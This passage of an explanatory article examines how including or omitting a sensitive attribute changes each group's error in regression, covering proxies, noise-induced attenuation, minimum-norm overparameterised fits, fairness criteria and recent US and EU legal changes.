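# Using or ignoring sensitive attributes in overparameterised regression: effects on each group's error

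## Sensitive attributes, proxies and the ways fairness is measured

Regression predicts a number from a set of measurements, called features. A lender can use it to estimate how much of a loan a borrower will repay, and a school can use it to estimate a pupil's final exam mark. The features might include income, past marks, attendance, postcode and several hundred others. One available feature may be a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, which records membership of a group that law or ethics protects. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether to include it.

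An aware model receives the sensitive attribute as an input, while a blind model does not. Some papers use "full" for aware, and "core" or "unaware" for blind. A blind model may still receive proxies, which are features or combinations of features that partly or wholly predict the attribute. Postcode is the standard example of a proxy for race.

A proxy can combine several columns. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) define a "component" of a linear model β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ as any sum in which each term is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. They measure a component's squared correlation with the sensitive attribute, and its variance as a share of the prediction's variance. A component is a proxy if both measures pass their thresholds. In one of their illustrations, β₁x₁ correlates too weakly with the attribute to qualify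 and β₂x₂ has too little influence on the prediction, but 0.7β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ passes both thresholds, so an auditor who checked one column at a time would miss it. Their definition covers only proxies that a model relies on, while the usual, wider definition describes the data regardless of how a model uses them.

### Why an organisation may leave the attribute out

Much of the reason for leaving sensitive attributes out of a model is legal. In US law, disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and a lender whose credit model uses race as an input is open to that charge. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that the common interpretation also rules out separate models for separate groups, and that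 Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages such models in hiring. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face falls harder on one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the company had required a high-school diploma for promotion although the diploma had little to do with the job. A model that leaves out race can still have a disparate impact through proxies.

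Federal agencies spent much of 2026 abandoning disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July, provides that the credit statute does not authorise disparate impact claims. The National Consumer Law Center's critique, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, quotes the rule's exception, under which neutral criteria remain unlawful if a lender designs or applies them as proxies with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging a group. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the Education Department will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026)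 describes a similar change in health care. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called the employment regulator's reading of Title VII unconstitutional.

The statutes have not changed. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and NCLC adds that the Fair Housing Act still supports such claims for mortgages. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general have promised to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. The credit rule also faces at least two lawsuits. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, dates the later one to 29 October. Using race in a model therefore looks as risky for a lender as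 it did before, but a model that ignores race and still affects groups unequally carries less federal risk than it did a year ago.

European law also restricts the use of sensitive attributes, through privacy rules. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids, with narrow exceptions, the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health, among other things. Sex and age are not on its list. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues from the case law of the European Court of Justice that even a postcode can count as sensitive data if it allows someone to infer ethnicity. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*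 (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The change has been in force since 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. An organisation can rely on the exception only if it cannot do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The exception does not cover a lender that wants to use ethnicity only to make its predictions more accurate.

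Fairness through unawareness is the idea that a model cannot discriminate by group if group membership is left out of its inputs. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trace criticism of this idea to Pedreshi and colleagues (2008) and Calders and Verwer (2010). These critics objected that other variables can encode group membership, so a model can still discriminate without it. Later critics added that withholding a feature may make predictions worse for every group. Höltgen and Oliver accept the first objection but argue that the loss of accuracy is far from inevitable.

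### Where the missing attribute's weight goes

In linear regression the encoding has an exact form, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Suppose that outcomes follow y = βx + γa + noise, where x is an ordinary feature, a is the sensitive attribute (0 or 1), and the noise is unrelated to both. With plentiful data, a blind regression of y on x alone arrives at the coefficient

β + γ · Cov(x, a) / Var(x).

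The blind model's coefficient on x includes part of the attribute's coefficient γ, in proportion to how well x predicts a, and includes none of it if x and a are uncorrelated.

Suppose a school has two equally large groups of pupils, and x has variance 1, with an average of +0.5 in group 0 and −0.5 in group 1, so that Cov(x, a) = −0.25. Let β be 3 marks and γ be −8 marks. The blind coefficient on x is then 3 + (−8)(−0.25) = 5, so the model adds 5 marks per unit of x instead of the true 3. The groups' average marks actually differ by 11 (3 from x and 8 from a), but the blind model predicts a difference of only 5. On average, it underpredicts group 0 by 3 marks and overpredicts group 1 by 3. An aware regression would get both averages right.

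### When many models fit the data exactly

The formula above assumes enough data to pin down every coefficient. A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, and then many different settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly. The smallest case is one equation in two unknowns. Suppose that the only training example has features (2, 1) and outcome 5. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ fits it whenever

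2w₁ + w₂ = 5.

The weights (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) all satisfy this. All three have zero training error, but for a new person with features (1, 3) they predict 5, 2.5 and 15. The data give no reason to choose one over another, so the training method determines the choice.

A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, the parameter vector with the smallest Euclidean length among all those that fit the training data exactly. In the example it is (2, 1), with squared length 5, compared with 6.25 for (2.5, 0) and 25 for (0, 5). Every other exact fit equals (2, 1) plus some multiple of (1, −2). The vector (1, −2) is an unseen direction, meaning a direction in feature space along which the training examples do not vary. Adding any multiple of it to the weights leaves the prediction for the training example unchanged, because 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0, but can greatly change the prediction for a new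 person. The minimum-norm solution puts no weight on unseen directions.

A ridge penalty expresses the same preference for short vectors more softly. It adds a charge on the squared length of the parameter vector, with strength λ, to the training error, so that the model minimises

(2w₁ + w₂ − 5)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²).

The ridge regression weights are (2, 1) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). With λ = 5, the weights shrink to (1, 0.5), and the model predicts 2.5 on its training example instead of 5. As the penalty λ falls towards zero, the weights approach (2, 1), which is the minimum-norm solution.

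Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, finds the minimum-norm solution without an explicit requirement to do so when a linear model is trained on squared error with weights starting at zero. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Each training example moves the weights along its own feature vector, so they remain a combination of training examples and never gain a component in an unseen direction. In the small example, with a step size of 0.05, the weights go from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), then to (1.5, 0.75), halving the remaining error each time as they approach (2, 1). Only one exact fit has no unseen component. By Pythagoras, it is also the shortest, since an unseen component is perpendicular to the rest and can only add length.

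The result depends on the starting point. If the same procedure starts from (1, −2), it never changes the unseen component and ends at (3, −1), which fits just as well. The argument also relies on linearity, so it does not carry over to neural networks in general. The step size must be small enough for the process to converge.

The omitted-variable formula no longer describes the effect of removing a feature. Deleting the second feature from the example changes the equation to 2w₁ = 5, so the first weight rises from 2 to 2.5. This shift depends on the one training example and the preference for short vectors, whereas with unlimited data it would depend on how the two features correlate in the population. The shift can change predictions for people unlike anyone in the training data, possibly more in one group than in another.

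### Fairness criteria for a predicted number

Most of the fairness literature deals with yes-or-no decisions, but its criteria have versions for regression. Here f is the prediction, Y is the true outcome, A is the sensitive attribute, and E[ · | A = a] is the average over group a.

- Mean parity: E[f | A = 0] = E[f | A = 1]. The average prediction is the same in every group.
- Full demographic parity: f is statistically independent of A. The whole distribution of predictions is the same in every group.
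- Equalised odds: f is independent of A among people with the same Y. Pupils who will in fact score 70 get the same spread of predictions whichever group they belong to.
- Calibration within groups: E[Y | f = v, A = a] = v for every prediction v and every group a. Among members of a group with prediction v, the average outcome is v.
- Equal group risk: E[(Y − f)² | A = 0] = E[(Y − f)² | A = 1]. Group risk is the expected squared error on members of one group, and the risk gap is the absolute difference between two groups' risks.
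- Counterfactual fairness: the prediction for a person would have had the same distribution if that person's sensitive attribute had been different and everything that the attribute causes had changed with it.

Mean parity, the weakest form of demographic parity, requires only that groups have the same average prediction. Suppose every pupil in one group has a prediction of 50, while half of the other group have 20 and half have 80. The averages are equal, but a scholarship cut-off of 60 admits nobody from the first group and half of the second. Yeom and colleagues, who use mean parity as their regression version of demographic parity, show that the squared correlation between a prediction f and a two-valued attribute A equals the squared gap in average predictions times Var(A)/Var(f). Mean parity therefore removes linear association with the attribute but may leave other kinds of dependence.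 Yeom and colleagues also doubt that parity is enough for fairness. If a policing model discriminated by race, lowering the scores of a few members of the disadvantaged race could equalise the averages, but the model would still be unfair to everyone in that race whose score did not change.

Equalised odds allows average predictions to differ between groups when their outcomes really differ. But it relies on the recorded outcome Y, so if past discrimination has distorted Y, a model that satisfies the criterion may reproduce that distortion.

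Equal group risk requires the same error for each group, regardless of whether the predictions are high or low. Fallah and colleagues measure unfairness by the risk gap, but they count one model as better than another only if it is at least as good on each group's error and on the gap, and strictly better on at least one of them. This is sensible because a designer can always close a risk gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group.

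Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires a causal model of how the attribute affects the other features, as well as data, and people can dispute any such model. A blind model can easily fail the test. If race affects where people live, changing a person's race in the causal model changes the postcode, and with it any prediction that relies on postcode.

### Calibration against parity

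Several of these criteria cannot hold together, and the simplest conflict takes one line to prove. Suppose that f is calibrated within groups. Sort the members of group a by their prediction. Those with prediction v have average outcome v, so averaging over all the values of v gives

E[Y | A = a] = E[ E[Y | f, A = a] | A = a ] = E[f | A = a].

If a model is calibrated within groups, each group's average prediction equals its average outcome. When the average outcomes differ between groups, the average predictions differ by the same amount, so the model fails mean parity and also full demographic parity, which is stricter. In the school example, the groups' marks differ by 11 on average, so any such model predicts an average difference of 11. The blind regression predicts a difference of 5, which is closer to parity, because it is miscalibrated in both groups. A designer who insists on mean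 parity when average outcomes differ has to give up calibration in at least one group, and usually loses some accuracy.

Calibration is still a fairly weak guarantee. A model that predicts the group's average mark for every pupil is perfectly calibrated within groups but cannot tell pupils in the same group apart. Calibrated predictors can also lead to different decisions. Höltgen and Oliver give an example with four equally common types of people, whose chances of a positive outcome are 0.4, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7. One predictor gives the first three types 0.45 and the last 0.7. A second groups the types into two pairs and gives one pair 0.475 and the other 0.55. A third gives everyone the overall average, 0.5125. All three are calibrated over the whole population and have the same mean prediction. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first accepts a quarter of the people, the second accepts half and the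 third accepts everyone.

For yes-or-no outcomes there are two well-known impossibility results. Chouldechova (2017) considered a classifier and three of its rates: its precision (the share of people flagged positive who really are), its miss rate (the share of true positives it fails to flag) and its false-positive rate (the share of true negatives it flags). If p is the base rate, the share of a group with a positive outcome, then

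false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · (1 − miss rate).

If a classifier has the same precision in two groups with different base rates, its miss rate and false-positive rate cannot both be equal across the groups, unless precision is perfect or the classifier misses every positive case. For example, if precision is 60% and the miss rate is 30% in both groups, base rates of 50% and 30% give false-positive rates of about 47% and 20%.

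Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) studied risk scores without a cut-off. They required calibration within each group and equal average scores across groups, both among actual positives and among actual negatives. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. If a group has base rate p, and its actual positives and negatives have average scores s₁ and s₀, calibration makes the group's overall average score equal p. Therefore p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = p, which rearranges to s₀ = (1 − s₁)·p/(1 − p). Two groups with different p can share the same s₁ and s₀ only when s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which means prediction is perfect.

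Neither theorem mentions squared error, but calibration constrains that as well. For a model calibrated within groups, a little algebra gives

group risk = Var(Y | A = a) − Var(f | A = a).

If outcomes vary equally in two groups, the groups have equal risk only when their predictions also vary equally. A group whose features carry less information gets predictions that stay closer to its average, so its risk is higher. This may happen in lending. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence from Blattner and Nelson (2021) that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups.

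## Noisy features and unlimited data

A group whose features carry less information tends to have higher risk, but the groups' risks can differ even when their features are equally noisy. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020), which builds on their *Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups for Linear Regression* (2019), shows this for regression with unlimited data, where the recorded outcomes are unbiased, one true linear rule holds for both groups, and everyone's features carry the same amount of random noise. Because the data are unlimited, overparameterisation plays no part in this gap. In a later paper, Khani and Liang (December 2020) separate the effects of noise and overparameterisation. Noisy features make an extra feature useful even to the best possible model, while overparameterisation can make one useful without any noise.

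### How noise flattens the line

Each person has a true feature z, which determines the outcome through y = α + βz. The modeller never sees z, only x = z + u, where the noise u averages zero and is unrelated to z and to group membership. If z is a pupil's knowledge of a subject, x could be the mark on one mock exam.

The least-squares slope of y on x is their covariance divided by the variance of x. Noise adds nothing to the covariance but does add to the variance, so the slope is

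Cov(x, y)/Var(x) = β · Var(z)/(Var(z) + Var(u)) = (1 − Λ)β,

where Λ = Var(u)/(Var(z) + Var(u)) is the noise's share of the variance in x.

Statisticians call this flattening "attenuation bias". According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), the slope shrinks by about 1% when the noise's spread is a tenth of the true feature's, 10% when it is a third, and 50% when the two are equal. Noise in the outcome y does not flatten the slope.

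For someone who has only x to go on, the flatter line is the best linear predictor. A very high mark usually owes something to luck, so the best guess lies closer to the average than the mark suggests. The trouble appears when people are sorted by what they really know. The fitted line passes through the population averages, so for people with true feature z

average of (y − ŷ) = Λβ(z − μ),

where ŷ is the prediction and μ is the population average of z. If β is positive, the model underpredicts people above the average and overpredicts people below it. Collecting more data only pins down the flattened slope more precisely. In this respect attenuation differs from the sampling error that Fallah and colleagues analyse. A shared sampling error can also hurt one group more than the other, because the groups' features are distributed differently, but it fades as the sample grows.

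With several features, Λ becomes the matrix (Σz + Σu)⁻¹Σu, where Σz and Σu are the covariance matrices of the true features and the noise. Deleting a feature is equivalent to adding infinite noise to it, so the same analysis covers missing features.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Khani and Liang define two discrepancies for each of two losses: the squared error and the residual y − ŷ, which is positive when the model underpredicts.

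- Statistical loss discrepancy is the absolute difference between the two groups' average losses. With squared error it is the risk gap. With residuals it is a gap in average underprediction, or residual gap for short.
- Counterfactual loss discrepancy compares a person with an imagined copy who has the same z but belongs to the other group. It is the population average of |L₀ − L₁|, where L₀ and L₁ are the person's expected losses with group labels 0 and 1.

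A model can do well on counterfactual discrepancy and badly on the difference between the groups' average losses, or the reverse. Suppose there are two types of people, and type 1 makes up a quarter of the first group and three quarters of the second. If a model has loss 1 on type 1 and loss 2 on type 2 in both groups, it has no counterfactual discrepancy, but the groups' average losses are 1.75 and 1.25. If the two losses are swapped in the second group only, both groups average 1.75, but each person's loss would change by 1 if their group changed.

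### What the blind model does

Let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' shares of the population, and let Δμ be the average of z in group 1 minus the average in group 0. The population average lies between the two group averages and closer to the larger group's. Putting each group's average into the formula for the residual gives

- group 0: −p₁ΛβΔμ,
- group 1: +p₀ΛβΔμ.

The residual gap is therefore |ΛβΔμ|. It does not depend directly on group size, but the smaller group has the larger error because its mean is further from the population mean. If measurement errors also shift one group's features up or down on average, as can happen with clinical data of unequal quality, the shift adds to this gap or offsets part of it.

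A group's risk is its squared average residual plus the variance of its residuals. Noise contributes equally to that variance in both groups, so it cancels from the difference. What remains is Khani and Liang's Proposition 1, with ΔV for the variance of z in group 1 minus the variance in group 0:

risk gap = |(Λβ)²ΔV − (p₁ − p₀)(ΛβΔμ)²|.

The counterfactual discrepancy is zero, since the blind model never sees the group and the noise is the same for everyone.

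In their worked example the true rule is simply y = z and the noise has variance 1. Group 0 is two thirds of the population, with mean 1 and variance 0.5. Group 1 has mean 4 and variance 1. The population mean is then 2. The variance of z is 2/3 within groups plus 2 between them, or 8/3 in all, which makes Λ = 1/(8/3 + 1) = 3/11. The blind model is

ŷ = (8/11)x + 6/11.

The model overpredicts group 0 by 3/11 on average and underpredicts group 1 by 6/11. Group 0's risk is (3/11)² + (3/11)² · 0.5 + (8/11)² = 0.64. Group 1 has a variance of 1 instead of 0.5, and its risk is (6/11)² + (3/11)² · 1 + (8/11)² = 0.90.

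### What the aware model does

An aware regression can raise or lower one group's whole line, so it has no need to explain the difference between group averages through x. Only variation within groups is left to determine the slope. That variation is smaller, so noise takes up a larger share of it:

Λ′ = Var(u)/(average variance of z within groups + Var(u)).

By Proposition 2, the slope becomes (1 − Λ′)β, so it accounts for only (1 − Λ′)βΔμ of the true difference βΔμ between the groups' average outcomes, and the group coefficient supplies the remaining Λ′βΔμ. The residual gap falls to zero, the risk gap becomes |(Λ′β)²ΔV|, and two people from different groups with the same z get average predictions that differ by |Λ′βΔμ|.

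In the example, Λ′ = 1/(2/3 + 1) = 0.6. Khani and Liang plot the aware model as ŷ = 0.4x + 1.8a + 0.6, where a is 0 or 1 depending on the group.

| | Blind | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Slope on x | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Average residual, group 0 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Average residual, group 1 | +0.55 | 0 |
| Risk, group 0 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Risk, group 1 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Risk gap | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Overall squared error | 0.73 | 0.40 |
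| Difference in average prediction at the same z | 0 | 1.8 |

Using the sensitive attribute lowers the average error in both groups but raises the error for some of their members. For someone in group 0 whose true z is 4, well above the group's average, the blind model predicts 3.45 on average and the aware model predicts 2.2. For someone in group 1 with the same z, the aware model would predict exactly 4. Switching a person's group label while keeping z fixed would change their expected squared error by about 3.3 on average over the whole population, which is several times either group's risk.

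The group coefficient reflects a real difference, since members of the higher-scoring group have higher true values on average at the same noisy score. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives the same expression for the difference in expected true value between candidates from the two groups who sit exactly at an admissions bar. The difference equals the noise share times the gap in group means, even with unbiased scoring. Treating people equally at the same x therefore conflicts with treating them equally at the same z.

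A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab applies this to hiring. Applicants count as qualified if their skill is above zero, but the employer sees only a noisy exam score. The cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes is −μ · Var(noise)/Var(skill), where μ is now the average skill in the applicant's group. If both variances are 1, the cut-off is 0 for a group with average skill 0 and 1 for a group with average skill −1. An applicant with skill 1 then has an 84% chance of passing in the first group and a 50% chance in the second.

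Khani and Liang summarise their results as a trade-off in which group information reduces the statistical discrepancy but increases the counterfactual one. This always holds for residuals, but for squared error it depends on the groups' sizes and variances. If the two groups in the example are equally large, the paper's formulas give risks of 0.73 and 0.77 for the blind model and 0.35 and 0.51 for the aware model. Both groups have lower risk with the aware model, but the gap between them grows from 0.03 to 0.16.

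The aware model can even raise one group's risk, because the groups still share a slope. Suppose a majority of 90% has variance 0.1, a minority of 10% has variance 4, their means are 10 apart, and the noise variance is still 1. The majority's low variance then makes the aware model's slope too flat for the minority. Moving from blind to aware cuts the majority's risk from 0.83 to 0.15 but raises the minority's from 1.59 to 1.91. A separate slope for the minority would lower its risk to 0.80.

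All of this assumes that the group label is accurate. US auditors often have to guess race from names and addresses, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that using these guesses makes the estimated group coefficients weighted mixtures of the true group effects. An aware model that uses guessed labels therefore cannot be relied on to close the residual gap between the true groups.

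Khani and Liang suggest measuring features repeatedly to estimate the noise and correct for it. In their example, just averaging two independent exams would halve the noise variance, cutting the blind model's residual gap from 0.82 to 0.47 and the aware model's group coefficient from 1.8 to 1.3.

### When the groups converge

Suppose group 0's average in the example rises from 1 to 4 after training, perhaps because its schools improve. The blind model now underpredicts both groups by 0.55, so its residual gap disappears. On average, the aware model is correct for group 1 but underpredicts group 0 by 1.8, because its group coefficient still reflects the difference between the groups in the training data. The blind model's residual gap depends instead on the difference between the groups among the people it is now scoring.

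Proposition 3 describes how quickly retraining repairs this. The two groups are equally large and equally varied. Their means are μ and −μ before the shift, and both are μ after it. For every batch of old data, the training set contains K batches of new data with correct outcomes. The blind model's residual gap on the new population is zero for every K, while the aware model's shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(K + 1).

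With a single feature, the gap has an exact formula. Suppose β = 1, the old means differ by 2, and the noise and the true feature within each group both have variance 1. The aware model's gap starts at 1 and falls to 0.40 after one new batch, 0.17 after four, and 0.09 after nine. Old data therefore continue to disadvantage a group that has already caught up, and closing the gap depends on new data with correct outcomes for its members. A lender that learns outcomes only for the applicants it accepts may not have such data.

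The Stanford AI Lab post uses the same point to answer readers who ask why a model should ignore group differences if using them reduces error. Many of these differences come from past exclusion, such as barring women from universities, and can change. A model that relies on them may also reinforce them if its rejections discourage future applicants.

### Crime, law-school and student data

Khani and Liang tested the theory on three public datasets, rescaling every feature and outcome to mean 0 and variance 1, so the differences below are in those units. The crime data describe US communities, not individuals, and the group label marks whether a community is in the top half by white share of population.

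| Data and grouping | Records | Features | Outcome | Larger group's share | Difference in mean outcome | Difference in outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, by race | 1,994 | 91 | Violent crime rate | 50% | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| Law students, by race | 20,798 | 25 | Final grade average | 86% | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Law students, by sex | 20,798 | 25 | Final grade average | 56% | 0.005 | 0.04 |
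| Secondary pupils, by sex | 649 | 33 | Final grade | 59% | 0.26 | 0.12 |

One experiment added equal random noise to every feature except the group label. Another wiped out features one by one, in random order, by adding noise of variance 10,000. Each result is an average over 100 random splits, with 80% of the records used for training and 20% for testing.

The blind model's residual gap grew with the noise in every case except law students grouped by sex, where the groups barely differ. The aware model's residual gap stayed at zero, while its group coefficient grew to roughly the size of the blind model's gap. With infinite noise, a blind model predicts the overall average for everyone, so its residual gap equals the difference in mean outcome, which is 1.10 for the communities and 0.87 for law students by race (see table).

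The results for squared error were less uniform. For law students grouped by race, noise widened the blind model's risk gap at the expense of the non-white minority, but did not widen the aware model's. This is consistent with the infinite-noise formulas, which give limiting gaps of about 0.5 for the blind model and 0.01 for the aware one. The risk gap also grew for the communities, where the limit is 0.96 for both models. The two groups of communities are equally large but differ greatly in variance, so knowing the group does not reduce the gap. The gap did not grow in either grouping by sex.

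To test how persistent the residual gap between groups is, Khani and Liang reweighted the records so that the groups had equal average features and outcomes. They then mixed 1,000 original records with K times as many reweighted ones. The blind model's gap was zero immediately, and the aware model's fell at about the predicted rate.

The real data break several of the theory's assumptions. The relationships are not exactly linear and may differ between groups, and the features were imperfect even before the experiments added noise. The pattern still appears, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But because the added noise was artificial, the experiments cannot show how much of the original gaps between groups came from measurement error.

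### Can a person's race or sex be changed in thought?

The counterfactual measure requires imagining the same person, with the same z, in the other group, and many philosophers and social scientists doubt that this makes sense for race or sex. One objection is that nobody can assign a person's race in an experiment. Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, argues that race is therefore not a causal variable in an important sense, though it can help to explain why other interventions affect people differently. Another objection is that race and sex precede almost everything else about a person, so holding z fixed while changing the group ignores any effect group membership has already had on z, a problem statisticians call post-treatment bias.

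Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, go further. Their main example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, largely because women applied more often to competitive departments. A causal model treats choice of department as an effect of sex and estimates what would happen if sex changed but the department did not. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many such "effects" are part of what sex is as a social status, so sex cannot be changed while they are held fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that the same counterfactual can be true or false depending on which imagined worlds are counted as similar to ours.

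Khani and Liang respond to the worries about manipulation and post-treatment bias by noting that researchers can vary how others perceive a person's group, as a well-known experiment did by putting different names on job applications. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that studying perceptions instead of traits deals with both problems. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024) disputes this, arguing that perceiving someone's race is often inseparable from perceiving other features relevant to the decision.

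Khani and Liang say that their measure, which holds z fixed, is meant to show only whether a decision-maker adds to the discrimination that already exists. This is close to the legal concept of disparate treatment. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) points out that US courts also reason this way. In a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination, the Supreme Court said its test was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Khani and Liang concede that nobody can observe z and that inferring it requires strong assumptions.

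The objections weaken the aware model's 1.8 less than the blind model's zero. The aware model takes the group label as an input, so changing the label changes the prediction by 1.8, regardless of what race or sex is. The blind model's zero depends on holding z fixed. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) argues that if an attribute shapes a person's other features, those features should change with it, as they do in counterfactual fairness. If group membership caused the whole difference of 3 between the groups' averages in the worked example, moving a person from group 0 to group 1 would raise the blind prediction by 2.2 and the aware prediction by 3.

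## When other features fully determine the attribute

When the other features are noisy, a regression that is given the sensitive attribute uses it because it carries information they lack. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) study a case where the other features contain no noise and fully determine both the outcome and the attribute, so the attribute adds no information. Models trained with and without the attribute would both be perfect given enough varied data. But when there are fewer training examples than features, removing the attribute still changes which exact fit the training method picks, which can lower one group's error while raising another's.

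Each person has d features, z = (z₁, …, z_d). The outcome is y = θ*·z and the attribute is s = β*·z, where θ* and β* are fixed weights unknown to the modeller. There are fewer training examples than features (n < d). The blind model is the minimum-norm solution that uses z alone, and the aware model is the one that uses both z and s. Khani and Liang call z the "core features" and s the "spurious feature". They study minimum-norm solutions because gradient descent tends to find them. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) gives the same reason. In Khani and Liang's analysis, a group can be any population of new people, whether or not its members have the same value of s.

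### A three-feature example

Let θ* = (2, 2, 2) and β* = (1, 2, −2), and let the only training example be z = (1, 0, 0), which has y = 2 and s = 1. Fitting this example without the attribute requires a weight of 2 on feature 1. Weight on the other two features would not improve the fit, so the blind model's weights are (2, 0, 0), with squared length 4. The aware model fits the example equally well with a weight of 1 on each of feature 1 and the attribute, which gives a squared length of 2.

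Since s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃ for everyone, the aware model's prediction is

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The aware model's effective weights on the three features are therefore (2, 2, −2). The training example contains no information about features 2 and 3, so the blind model gives them weight 0, while the aware model gives them weights derived from its weight on the attribute. The derived weight is exactly right for feature 2. For feature 3 it is −2, which is further from the true weight of 2 than the blind model's 0.

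For a given group, let Σ₂₂ be the average of z₂², Σ₃₃ the average of z₃², and Σ₂₃ the average of z₂z₃. (If the features average zero, these are variances and a covariance.) The blind model misses 2z₂ + 2z₃ of each person's outcome, and the aware model misses 4z₃, so

- blind risk = 4Σ₂₂ + 8Σ₂₃ + 4Σ₃₃,
- aware risk = 16Σ₃₃.

The aware model has the lower risk exactly when Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃ > 3Σ₃₃. The preprint misprints this condition and, in one sentence, swaps the group that gains from removing the attribute with the group that loses. A Stanford AI Lab post about the paper repeats the swap.

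| Group | Blind risk | Aware risk |
|---|---|---|
| Varies only on feature 2 | 4Σ₂₂ | 0 |
| Varies only on feature 3 | 4Σ₃₃ | 16Σ₃₃ |

Suppose a population consists of one group of each kind, with Σ₂₂ = 1 in one and Σ₃₃ = 1 in the other. The blind model has a risk of 4 in both groups. The aware model has a risk of 0 in the feature-2 group and 16 in the feature-3 group, so its overall risk is lower than the blind model's if the feature-3 group makes up less than a quarter of the population. If that group makes up 10%, using the attribute cuts the overall risk from 4 to 1.6 but raises that group's risk from 4 to 16.

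### Deriving the two solutions

Let Π be the projection onto the seen directions. It keeps the part of a vector that is a combination of training examples and discards the rest. The matrix I − Π, where I is the identity, keeps the unseen part. In the example, Π keeps the first entry of a vector and sets the other two to zero.

Every exact fit that uses z alone has the same seen part as θ*. The minimum-norm fit has no unseen part, so the blind model's weights are Πθ*.

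For the aware model, hold the attribute's weight at some value w. The weights on z then have to produce what remains of the outcome, y − ws = (θ* − wβ*)·z, on the training examples, and the shortest weights that do so are Π(θ* − wβ*). The total squared length, including the attribute's own weight, is

‖Πθ* − wΠβ*‖² + w² = ‖Πθ*‖² − 2w·θ*ᵀΠβ* + w²(1 + β*ᵀΠβ*).

This is a quadratic in w, and its lowest point is at

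ŵ = θ*ᵀΠβ* / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*).

The numerator measures how well the outcome's weights and the attribute's weights align in the seen directions. If it is zero, the attribute gets no weight and the two models are identical. In the denominator, β*ᵀΠβ* is the squared length of the seen part of the attribute's weights, and the 1 comes from the penalty on w². In the example, ŵ = 2/(1 + 1) = 1.

Replacing s with β*·z turns the aware model into an equivalent model on z alone, with weights

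Πθ* + ŵ(I − Π)β*.

The two models match in the seen directions and differ only because the aware model adds ŵ times the unseen part of the attribute's weights. An organisation could therefore get the aware model's predictions from a model that never receives the attribute. Khani and Liang use this equivalence to design a remedy that relies on unlabelled data.

### Proposition 1: which groups gain

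Write u = (I − Π)θ* for the unseen part of the outcome's weights and v = (I − Π)β* for the unseen part of the attribute's. For a person with features z, the blind model's error is u·z and the aware model's is (u − ŵv)·z. Squaring these and averaging over a group gives

- blind risk = uᵀΣu,
- aware risk = uᵀΣu − 2ŵ·uᵀΣv + ŵ²·vᵀΣv,

where Σ is the matrix of the group's average products, with entries such as Σ₂₃ above. Khani and Liang call Σ a covariance matrix, but they do not subtract the means, so a group whose average on an unseen feature is far from zero can have a high risk even if its members barely differ from one another.

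Proposition 1 follows directly. The aware model has the lower risk exactly when ŵ and uᵀΣv have the same sign and

|ŵ| < 2|uᵀΣv| / vᵀΣv.

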